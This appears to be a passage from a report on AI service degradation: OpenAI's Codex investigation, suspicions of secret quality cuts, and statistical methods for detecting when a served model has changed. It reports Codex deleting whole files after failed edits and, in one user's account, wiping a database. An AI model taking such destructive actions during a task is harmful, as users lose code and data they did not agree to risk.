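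A frozen model can still run on faulty software, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in August 2025. The researchers looked for this by checking whether answer lengths stayed stable, but a fault that occasionally produces a wrong word would barely affect length. Software faults still probably did not cause the overall trend, because they would have had to affect nearly every model, from several companies, without changing the ranking.

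Harder prompts could also have caused the rise. The log contains no prompt text, but the rise was still 1.30 points a month on prompts labelled as easy, in English and limited to one question.

The reason standards rose is less certain. The models on Arena improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. People may have got used to better answers. But the models improved at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate this effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

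The data, from May 2023 to August 2024, record votes by people who chose to compare chatbots, not complaints from paying customers. If users of Codex or Claude Code became pickier at the same rate, the change would be about 0.4 points a week. That could steadily increase complaints, but it would not explain why those about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025.

User opinion can also change suddenly without a fault. On Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and jumped again during a surge of visitors that August. But the share fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived, so better competitors do not always make people judge existing models more harshly right away.

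### OpenAI's Codex investigation

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, which had increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. The team saw no immediate sign of worse performance when it used Codex or in its main product statistics, but Tibo wrote that the problem was "worth the full-time attention of some of our best engineers".

The team announced its plan a week before it published the results. It first improved the /feedback command so that users could label a result as good, bad or a bug. The command also linked each report to the servers and hardware involved, so engineers could trace a conversation through the whole system to the machine that had produced the answers. They sorted more than 100 reports a day.

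All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as customers. A separate group of engineers spent Monday to Friday proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

The team also looked for problems that users had not reported. It trained statistical models to relate user retention, hour by hour, to details such as the software version, operating system, time of day, server group, hardware and subscription. If people served by one type of machine stop using Codex sooner than similar people served by other types, those machines may be giving worse answers.

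| Finding | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse evaluation results, with some support from the retention data | Removed the hardware |
| Repeated compaction | Performance fell as Codex summarised a conversation more times | Avoided summaries of summaries and warned users about long conversations |
| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and tried to create it again | Promised limits on risky sequences of edits |
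| Long waits | The model retried some tasks with longer and longer time limits | Planned to improve how models handle long-running tasks |
| Constrained sampling | Some answers changed language in the middle of a sentence | Promised a fix within days |

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. If the conversation grows too long again, the next summary may be based partly on the first. Suppose a programmer says early on that Codex must not touch the payments code because another team is changing it. The first summary might keep the rule but drop the reason, and the second might drop the rule too. An increasing share of sessions used compaction, so more users were exposed to this problem even if the model stayed the same.

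The failed edits were rare but could do more damage. Codex normally changes a file by describing the lines to remove and add. When such an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the whole file and wrote a new one. If the user interrupted it after the deletion, or writing the new file also failed, the file was lost.

The constrained-sampling bug was in the software that keeps the model's output in a required format. The bug gave the model sequences of tokens unlike those it normally processed. One English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Someone with ten sessions a day would encounter it less than once every 40 days on average, so it can't explain widespread complaints.

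The team also ruled out several possible causes. It evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, with web search on and off, and with the prompt changes of the previous two months. None of these accounted for a decline. It also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the Responses API, the layer that converts requests into tokens, and the libraries it uses.

Some of the change came from users. They were connecting more external tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups.

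OpenAI's conclusion that several small problems had combined is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The company did not estimate how much each problem contributed, how much worse the older hardware was, or what share of requests that hardware handled. It also published the report before some fixes had reached users, so it could not say whether they reduced complaints. It did set up a permanent team to check how well Codex works in practice.

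### The fault reported in January 2026

The claim that the investigation missed a fault is partly right. The developer johnzfitch reported the fault in GitHub issue 8945 on 8 January 2026. For security, Codex had been removing certain settings before it started other programs on the user's computer, including some that list the folders containing shared code. Without them, a script might not find a fast mathematics library or the software for using a GPU, and might use a much slower method without warning. In his test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it.

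OpenAI confirmed the fault in its release notes for Codex 0.80.0, where it mentioned slowdowns of "10x+" and thanked him for his investigation. In the explanation attached to its fix, OpenAI added that it had introduced the security measure as a precaution, without a known threat. The measure did not apply to debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults, so tests on those builds would not have revealed the problem.

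The fault first shipped on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0, and was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. The team had evaluated versions from before and after the change without finding the fault, probably because the test tasks did not rely on the affected libraries.

But johnzfitch also writes that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks and "walked away without a root cause", which makes the fault he found sound like the cause of the autumn's complaints. OpenAI describes a much shorter investigation that found several causes, and it does not connect the fault with those complaints in its release notes. The complaints began about two weeks before the fault shipped, and the fault slowed programs on some users' computers rather than making the model's answers worse.

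It might still have contributed, because a test that runs ten times more slowly could exceed its time limit, and the Codex team had noticed the model retrying tasks with longer limits. Nobody has published evidence that the two were connected, or a count of the users affected.

### The suspicion of deliberate cuts

Users already suspected secret cuts in 2023, when a widely read post about GPT-4's supposedly leaked design claimed that OpenAI had lowered quality to save computing power. Users made similar guesses in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*. One wondered whether the model was getting "fewer compute cycles" before the launch of GPT-5.2, and another told the company to stop "upgrading" models to save costs, but neither offered any measurements.

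Providers have a reason to cut quality. Every token uses computing power, while many subscribers pay a flat fee, so shorter reasoning or a smaller model would free capacity for other customers. A small decline would also be hard for any one user to prove. But providers that cut quality risk losing users. Several people in the same thread had already moved their programming work to Claude or Gemini, and evidence of a secret cut would probably drive away many more.

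OpenAI denied the 2023 claim, and some users took the denial as gaslighting. Narayanan and Kapoor did not know whether the claim was true, but they were sure that the prime-number study did not support it. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not making that claim. Anthropic's 2025 denial was more specific because it ruled out particular reasons for reducing quality, such as server load. A specific denial is riskier for a company if it is false, but outsiders still can't check it.

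The companies have made deliberate trade-offs, such as Claude Code's lower default effort and OpenAI's switches to smaller models, and users did not always know about them at the time. However, Anthropic announced its change inside the product, and OpenAI gave a security reason for its account restrictions. These cases are good reasons to doubt any claim that providers never accept weaker answers, but they do not establish that a provider secretly gives ordinary customers a cheaper model to save money.

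Outsiders could test part of the suspicion by giving a service the same tasks at busy and quiet times, from several accounts, for a few weeks. Stable results would make quality cuts during busy periods unlikely, though they would not rule out a permanent cut. Worse results at busy times would be important evidence of a problem but not of intent, because larger batches or different hardware could also change the answers.

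The most useful internal records for establishing intent would show which model and settings handled each request, who approved the changes, and what reasons they gave at the time. An independent auditor or a court could compare these records with the company's public statements.

### Which complaints deserve attention

Complaints are common whether or not a service has a fault. Their value as evidence depends on how much more likely they are when a fault exists. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

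odds of a fault after the complaint = odds before × (chance of the complaint with a fault ÷ chance without one)

One reproducible example can be stronger evidence of a fault than many vague complaints, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault this week, and vague complaints appear in 90 per cent of weeks with a fault and 60 per cent of weeks without one. Seeing such complaints raises the chance of a fault only to about 14 per cent. Now suppose a user posts a prompt that reliably worked last week and reliably fails today. If this happens in 30 per cent of weeks with a fault and 1 per cent of weeks without one, it raises the chance from 10 to about 77 per cent.

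The Codex forum thread contains many posts of the first kind. It opens with "Maybe it's me", and its contributors disagree about which version was good. One preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Another got more consistent results from GPT-5.2 after adopting a fixed prompt template, although tasks then often took more than ten minutes. One user had much stronger evidence of a failure, because Codex had wiped a database and then reported doing so. This does not establish that Codex had become worse, since an earlier version might have made the same mistake.

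johnzfitch gave OpenAI a short test that anyone could repeat, along with the size of the slowdown and the code change that caused it. OpenAI merged a fix within about a day. Most users can't trace a fault to a line of code, but they can save the prompt, the settings and both answers, and run the prompt several times, because a single bad answer may be due to chance.

When complaints start suddenly, engineers can compare the date with a list of recent changes. Complaints about Anthropic's models spiked on the day of its load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. A spike may also follow a competitor's launch or a widely shared post, so it is most informative when many users independently report the same new symptom. A real fault can also cause complaints that build gradually. Anthropic's routing error, for example, stayed small for more than three weeks before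 it grew.

Complaints are even more useful when the company can link them to a version or server. Suppose one group of servers handles 5 per cent of Codex sessions. If it accounts for 3 of 20 bad-result reports, chance would produce a share at least that high about one time in 13. If it accounts for 30 of 200, the same proportion, chance would almost never produce that result. The Codex team wanted a lot of feedback for this reason, and it asked users to label good results as well as bad ones.

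## How outsiders can tell that a served model has changed

To tell whether a served model has changed, outsiders have to compare many old answers with many new ones. Rerunning one saved prompt isn't enough, because random word choice and differences in how requests are batched make a chatbot's answers vary even when the provider has changed nothing.

Outsiders can use a two-sample test to check whether a service's answers have changed. Let P be the distribution of its answers to some prompts in May, meaning every possible answer with its probability, and Q the distribution for the same prompts in June. The tester sees only samples from each, and checks whether the samples differ more than chance would explain if P and Q were the same. A good test has few false alarms and high power, meaning it usually detects a real difference.

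The two samples can also come from different endpoints. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open model's weights, run a reference copy and compare a company's version with it. For a closed model such as Claude, a tester can only compare the service with itself at an earlier date, so a fault that was already present in the first sample will look normal.

### A small permutation test

Some providers report the log-probability of each token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.60 has a log-probability of about −0.51. A tester could send the same prompt four times in May and four times in June, and record one token's log-probability each time.

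| Month | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.53 | −0.515 |
| June | −0.54 | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.5625 |

The averages differ by 0.0475. If nothing has changed, the labels "May" and "June" are arbitrary, and each of the 70 ways to divide the eight numbers into two groups of four was equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference of at least 0.0475, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9 per cent. That is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent, so the tester concludes that something changed.

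If −0.53 and −0.54 had swapped places, four of the 70 divisions would have given a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value would have been 5.7 per cent, too high to rule out chance at that limit. With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so the software tries a random selection of them.

The method works for any distribution, but it assumes that the two groups differ only in date. If a tester sampled at night in May and at midday in June, any difference might be due only to heavier server load.

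### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared complete pieces of text. In their main tests, they gave a model the openings of 25 Wikipedia paragraphs in five languages and asked it to continue each one for up to 50 tokens, typically ten times.

To compare two continuations, their software counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then combines the average matches for each prompt:

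D = (match within P) + (match within Q) − 2 × (match between P and Q)

If P and Q are the same, answers from different groups match each other about as well, on average, as answers from the same group, and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 per cent of positions on average, two answers from the tested endpoint at 23 per cent, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 20 per cent. D is then 0.20 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.20, or 0.03. D is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, and the tester can judge its size with a permutation test.

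In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 failed. At the significance level they used, false alarms should account for fewer than one of these failures. Perplexity failed with all four models it served, and Amazon Bedrock failed with three. Perplexity's answers appeared less varied than those from Meta's weights, and for Llama 3 8B the difference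 was about as large as if the company had substituted GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed an optimisation likely to affect answers, in its case quantisation. Either the quantisation had little effect or the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the research before publication.

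Each audit cost less than $1, but running one every hour for a year could cost almost $8,760.

In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues also compared generated text, but they first reduced it to features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. Their method needs a lot of text, so they had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets.

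### Tracking the scores of one token

A log-probability holds more information than a word. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.57, a tester who sees only words needs thousands of answers to notice, while one who sees the log-probability may need only a handful. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this, in which the prompt is the single letter "x" and the answer is a single token.

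The endpoint returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token, usually between five and 20 of them. They fluctuate from request to request, so the software averages them over several requests and calculates:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first sample, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens in either sample. If a token is missing from one response's list, the software gives it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test on S gives the p-value.

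A prompt consisting of just the letter "x" can reveal a change to a model's coding ability or manners, because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights and so shifts its scores on nearly every prompt. Longer prompts were only slightly better at detecting changes.

The researchers compared methods on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. They scored each method by the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the whole-answer test. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, was hard to detect with any method.

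Sending one such request every hour costs about $0.14 a year at the prices assumed for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the whole-answer test and $332 for the algebra questions. Each comparison pools several hours of requests, so it does not detect a change instantly.

The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months in 2025. They compared each day's hourly responses with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

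Most of the endpoints served open models, so the rates are more informative than the totals. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes, all to closed models, in 11.3 years of combined tracking time, or 0.27 changes per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year. A company hosting an open model can still change how it runs the model. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had no detected changes, but these were API endpoints, so the result doesn't cover ChatGPT.

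The true number of changes was probably higher. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means roughly that the listed tokens became 2.7 times more or less likely on average. This threshold excludes many of the small changes the method had detected in the laboratory.

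xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The main weakness is that most endpoints don't return the scores. Only 23 per cent did so among the 710 that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the field study, so the study has no data on the Claude faults of August and September 2025. Providers can also unintentionally make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

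### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents B3IT, a method that doesn't need scores. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the best next token.

These prompts are extremely sensitive at a low temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the softmax formula gives the leading token a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.05.

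| Gap between the two tokens | T = 1, before and after | T = 0.01, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tied (g rises from 0 to 0.05) | 50% to 51.2% | 50% to 99.3% |
| Clear leader (g rises from 2 to 2.05) | 88.1% to 88.6% | Practically 100% both times |

When the top tokens are tied and the temperature is low, a small update shifts the answers from an even mixture to nearly always the same word, which a tester can see after a few requests, but the same update is invisible when one token is clearly the most likely. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the detectable signal from a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and vanishes if they are not.

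Rounding creates many exact ties between a model's most likely next tokens, which would otherwise be almost impossible. The software looks for these ties by sending a short prompt three times at a temperature of zero, and keeps the prompt as a "border input" if the answers differ. The researchers tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78 per cent of the endpoints. They used up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, plus some extra requests for models whose reasoning can't be switched off.

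To monitor an endpoint, the software records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then regularly collects three new answers to each. With only three answers, an input that is still evenly balanced between two answers has a one in four chance of giving the same one every time. The chance of all five inputs doing this at once is only about 1 in 1,000, so the researchers averaged the results over the inputs.

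The researchers monitored fewer endpoints than they had covered in the search, testing 53 from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. They counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, recording that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters. Two of the others, on DeepSeek models at other companies, may reflect a similar replacement.

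Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. On the altered test models, at GPT-4.1 prices, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67.

Border inputs are specific to a model, so testers may have to find new ones after every change. B3IT also requires testers to see the first token the model writes, so it could not run on two of Amazon's endpoints, where the hidden reasoning came first.

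### Fingerprints that accumulate evidence

A test repeated every few hours will eventually give a false alarm by chance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system designed to address this problem.

Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests, spread over a fixed set of prompts. Software converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers:

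E = 2 × (distance between old and new) − (distance within old) − (distance within new)

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. The software sums E over all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test.

It then turns the series of p-values into e-values, which work like payouts from bets that the endpoint has changed. If it hasn't, each pound staked returns at most one pound on average, so a tester who starts with one pound and keeps reinvesting has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. Several weak results can combine into strong evidence. For example, a tester who gets back 1.2 pounds per pound staked at every fingerprint would pass 20 pounds after 17 fingerprints.

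In validation tests, the researchers ran a model on their own server and changed one thing at a time. Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, a different inference engine and a switch to 8-bit weights at the next fingerprint. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. The results are encouraging, but the paper gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a cost per fingerprint.

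The researchers also monitored companies that host Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint counted as a change, while Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable. In December the system reported a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

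The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What the tester sends | What the tester compares | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 20–25 prompts, ten times each | Whole answers | Under $1 per audit | Expensive to run continuously |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | Scores of one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | Most endpoints hide scores |
| B3IT | Five border inputs, three times each | First token | $0.52 a year, hourly | New prompts for each model |
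| Stability Monitor | 800 short requests | Embeddings of short answers | Not published | Slow on small changes |

### A change may do no harm

Each of these methods tests only whether P equals Q, so it can't distinguish an update that improves a model from one that ruins it. Parasail's new hardware set off an alarm, but nobody reported that its answers got worse. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the program that splits text into tokens.

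A bigger difference between two endpoints is somewhat more likely to matter. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores. Much of the remaining variation came from pairs of endpoints that both failed most problems, but in different ways.

It makes sense to run a cheap test every hour and use the results to decide when to pay for a proper evaluation of quality. The results also show the date of the change, which complaints usually don't.

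A test that detects no change is weaker evidence than one that detects a change, because a provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt the provider more than an undisclosed update would. There is no evidence that any provider has done this.

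### Which of the documented faults would these tests have caught?

None of the four papers tests its method on the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the answers below are inferences from how the methods work.

| Fault | Would an outside test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Yes, if the tester could send prompts to ChatGPT's version |
| GPT-5.5-mini served as GPT-5.6 Pro | Yes, but only from an affected account |
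| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Very unlikely at 0.8% of requests, possible at 16% |
| Corrupted output from Claude | Uncertain, though stray characters are easy to search for |
| Claude's lost top token | Uncertain, and hard to see with border inputs |
| Older hardware serving some Codex requests | Possibly, depending on the share of requests |
| The three changes to Claude Code | No, for tests that use the API |

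The GPT-4o update is the easiest case to detect because new training changes the weights. But a test that detects changed weights would also have flagged every earlier update to GPT-4o, and would not have shown that this one made the model flatter people.

Faults that affect few requests are much harder to detect. If a share w of requests goes to faulty servers, the tester samples a mixture of good and bad answers, and the distance D falls to w² times its full value. Suppose D between the faulty and normal servers were 0.03, as it was between Perplexity's Llama and Meta's. With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, the tester would be looking for a D of 0.00077. With 0.8 per cent misrouted, it would be about 0.000002, which no affordable sample could separate from zero. The energy distance shrinks in the same way. The log-probability statistic S shrinks only in proportion to w, but with 0.8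 per cent misrouted it would still be less than a hundredth of its full value.

Because of Anthropic's sticky routing, outside testers would also have needed several accounts and many separate sessions for a fair chance of reaching the faulty servers.

It is unclear how often Claude's output was corrupted, because Anthropic's notice about Opus 4.1, as quoted by Willison, refers only to "some requests". The fault lasted 56.5 hours, long enough for an hourly test to run many times. But if it affected one token in 1,000, a test that reads only the first token of each answer would rarely have detected it. Searching longer answers for Thai or Chinese characters would have worked better than any of the four methods.

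B3IT has particular difficulty detecting the fault that dropped the most likely token. On a border input, two tokens are tied as the most likely. If faulty software discards one, it outputs the other, which the tester has already recorded as normal. A prompt with one clear answer would reveal more at a temperature of zero. Log-probability tracking could also have missed the fault, because the software dropped the token after the model had calculated the probabilities.

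A tester who sent the prompts through Claude Code instead of the API would probably have noticed the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt. But that test would also pick up harmless edits to the system prompt, and it would still not have detected the deleted reasoning if the sessions were short.

### Daily benchmark trackers

A benchmark tracker measures quality directly by giving a service the same kind of tasks every day and publishing the share it solves. Marginlab's tracker, for example, runs the latest version of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day. Its operators say they have no affiliation with the model developers, and Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

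Because the tracker uses the real product, it covers the harness as well as the model. Its weakness is its small number of tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the smallest change in success rate that counts as significant. A true drop of that size would pass the threshold only about half the time, so the last column gives the drop that the tracker would detect 80 per cent of the time, calculated from the same figures.

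| Tasks | Time at 50 a day | Change needed for significance | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8 points | About 20 points |
| 350 | 1 week | 4.8 points | About 7 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3 points | About 3 points |

The word limits were in Claude Code's system prompt for four days. The tracker would have run 200 tasks in that time, far too few to detect a 3 per cent drop. The lower default effort lasted 34 days, long enough to detect a drop of about three points if the tracker used the default setting.

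In January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 per cent over the previous month, according to the opening comment in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a Hacker News thread started by qwesr123. The changes in Anthropic's April postmortem can't explain the drop, because the first of them came in March. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but a tracker that tests for significance every day at the 5 per cent level will give about 18 daily false alarms a year, and its weekly and monthly figures add more chances of a false alarm.

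Cost also limits these projects. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, an earlier attempt, tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

### Model makers' checks on other hosts

When a company releases a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own serving stacks and sell access under the same name. Users who get poor answers may blame the model rather than the provider. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how this happened with Kimi.

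After the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings, and made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 when the model reasons. It then noticed a large difference between its service and a third-party host's on another benchmark. Tests of more hosts showed that such differences were widespread.

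Moonshot AI had already published a tool, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, for one part of the problem. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of it, the tool sends a host the same conversations Moonshot used and compares when the model calls a tool, and with what instructions, against the official results. In Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking called a tool 1,958 times on Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 times on Fireworks, 13 per cent fewer. All of these calls were correctly formatted, so a check for formatting errors would have found nothing wrong at Fireworks.

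Some of that gap could be chance, since the tests ran at a temperature of 1.0. Moonshot lists a minimum similarity of only 73 per cent between when its standard service calls tools and when its faster one, Turbo, does.

A poor result is not always the host's fault. A developer running Kimi K2 on the inference engine vLLM used the verifier to find out why the model's tool calls fell short of Moonshot's. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to get versions of the model with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the text the model reads. Moonshot supplies those templates with the model, so at least part of the fix was in Moonshot's files.

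The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the right settings, and the host must pass it before the others run. Two checks cover image input, one covers tool calls, and one uses full programming tasks. The last uses competition mathematics, because its very long answers expose memory and compression faults that short tests miss. Moonshot has published the code for all the checks except the programming tasks. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and has promised a public leaderboard.

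These checks measure quality, which the four change-detection methods don't, and Moonshot knows how its model should behave. Moonshot competes with the companies it is grading, since it also sells access to Kimi, but they can run most of the tests themselves. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is too much for a daily check, so a host could pass and then install a faulty update before the next run.
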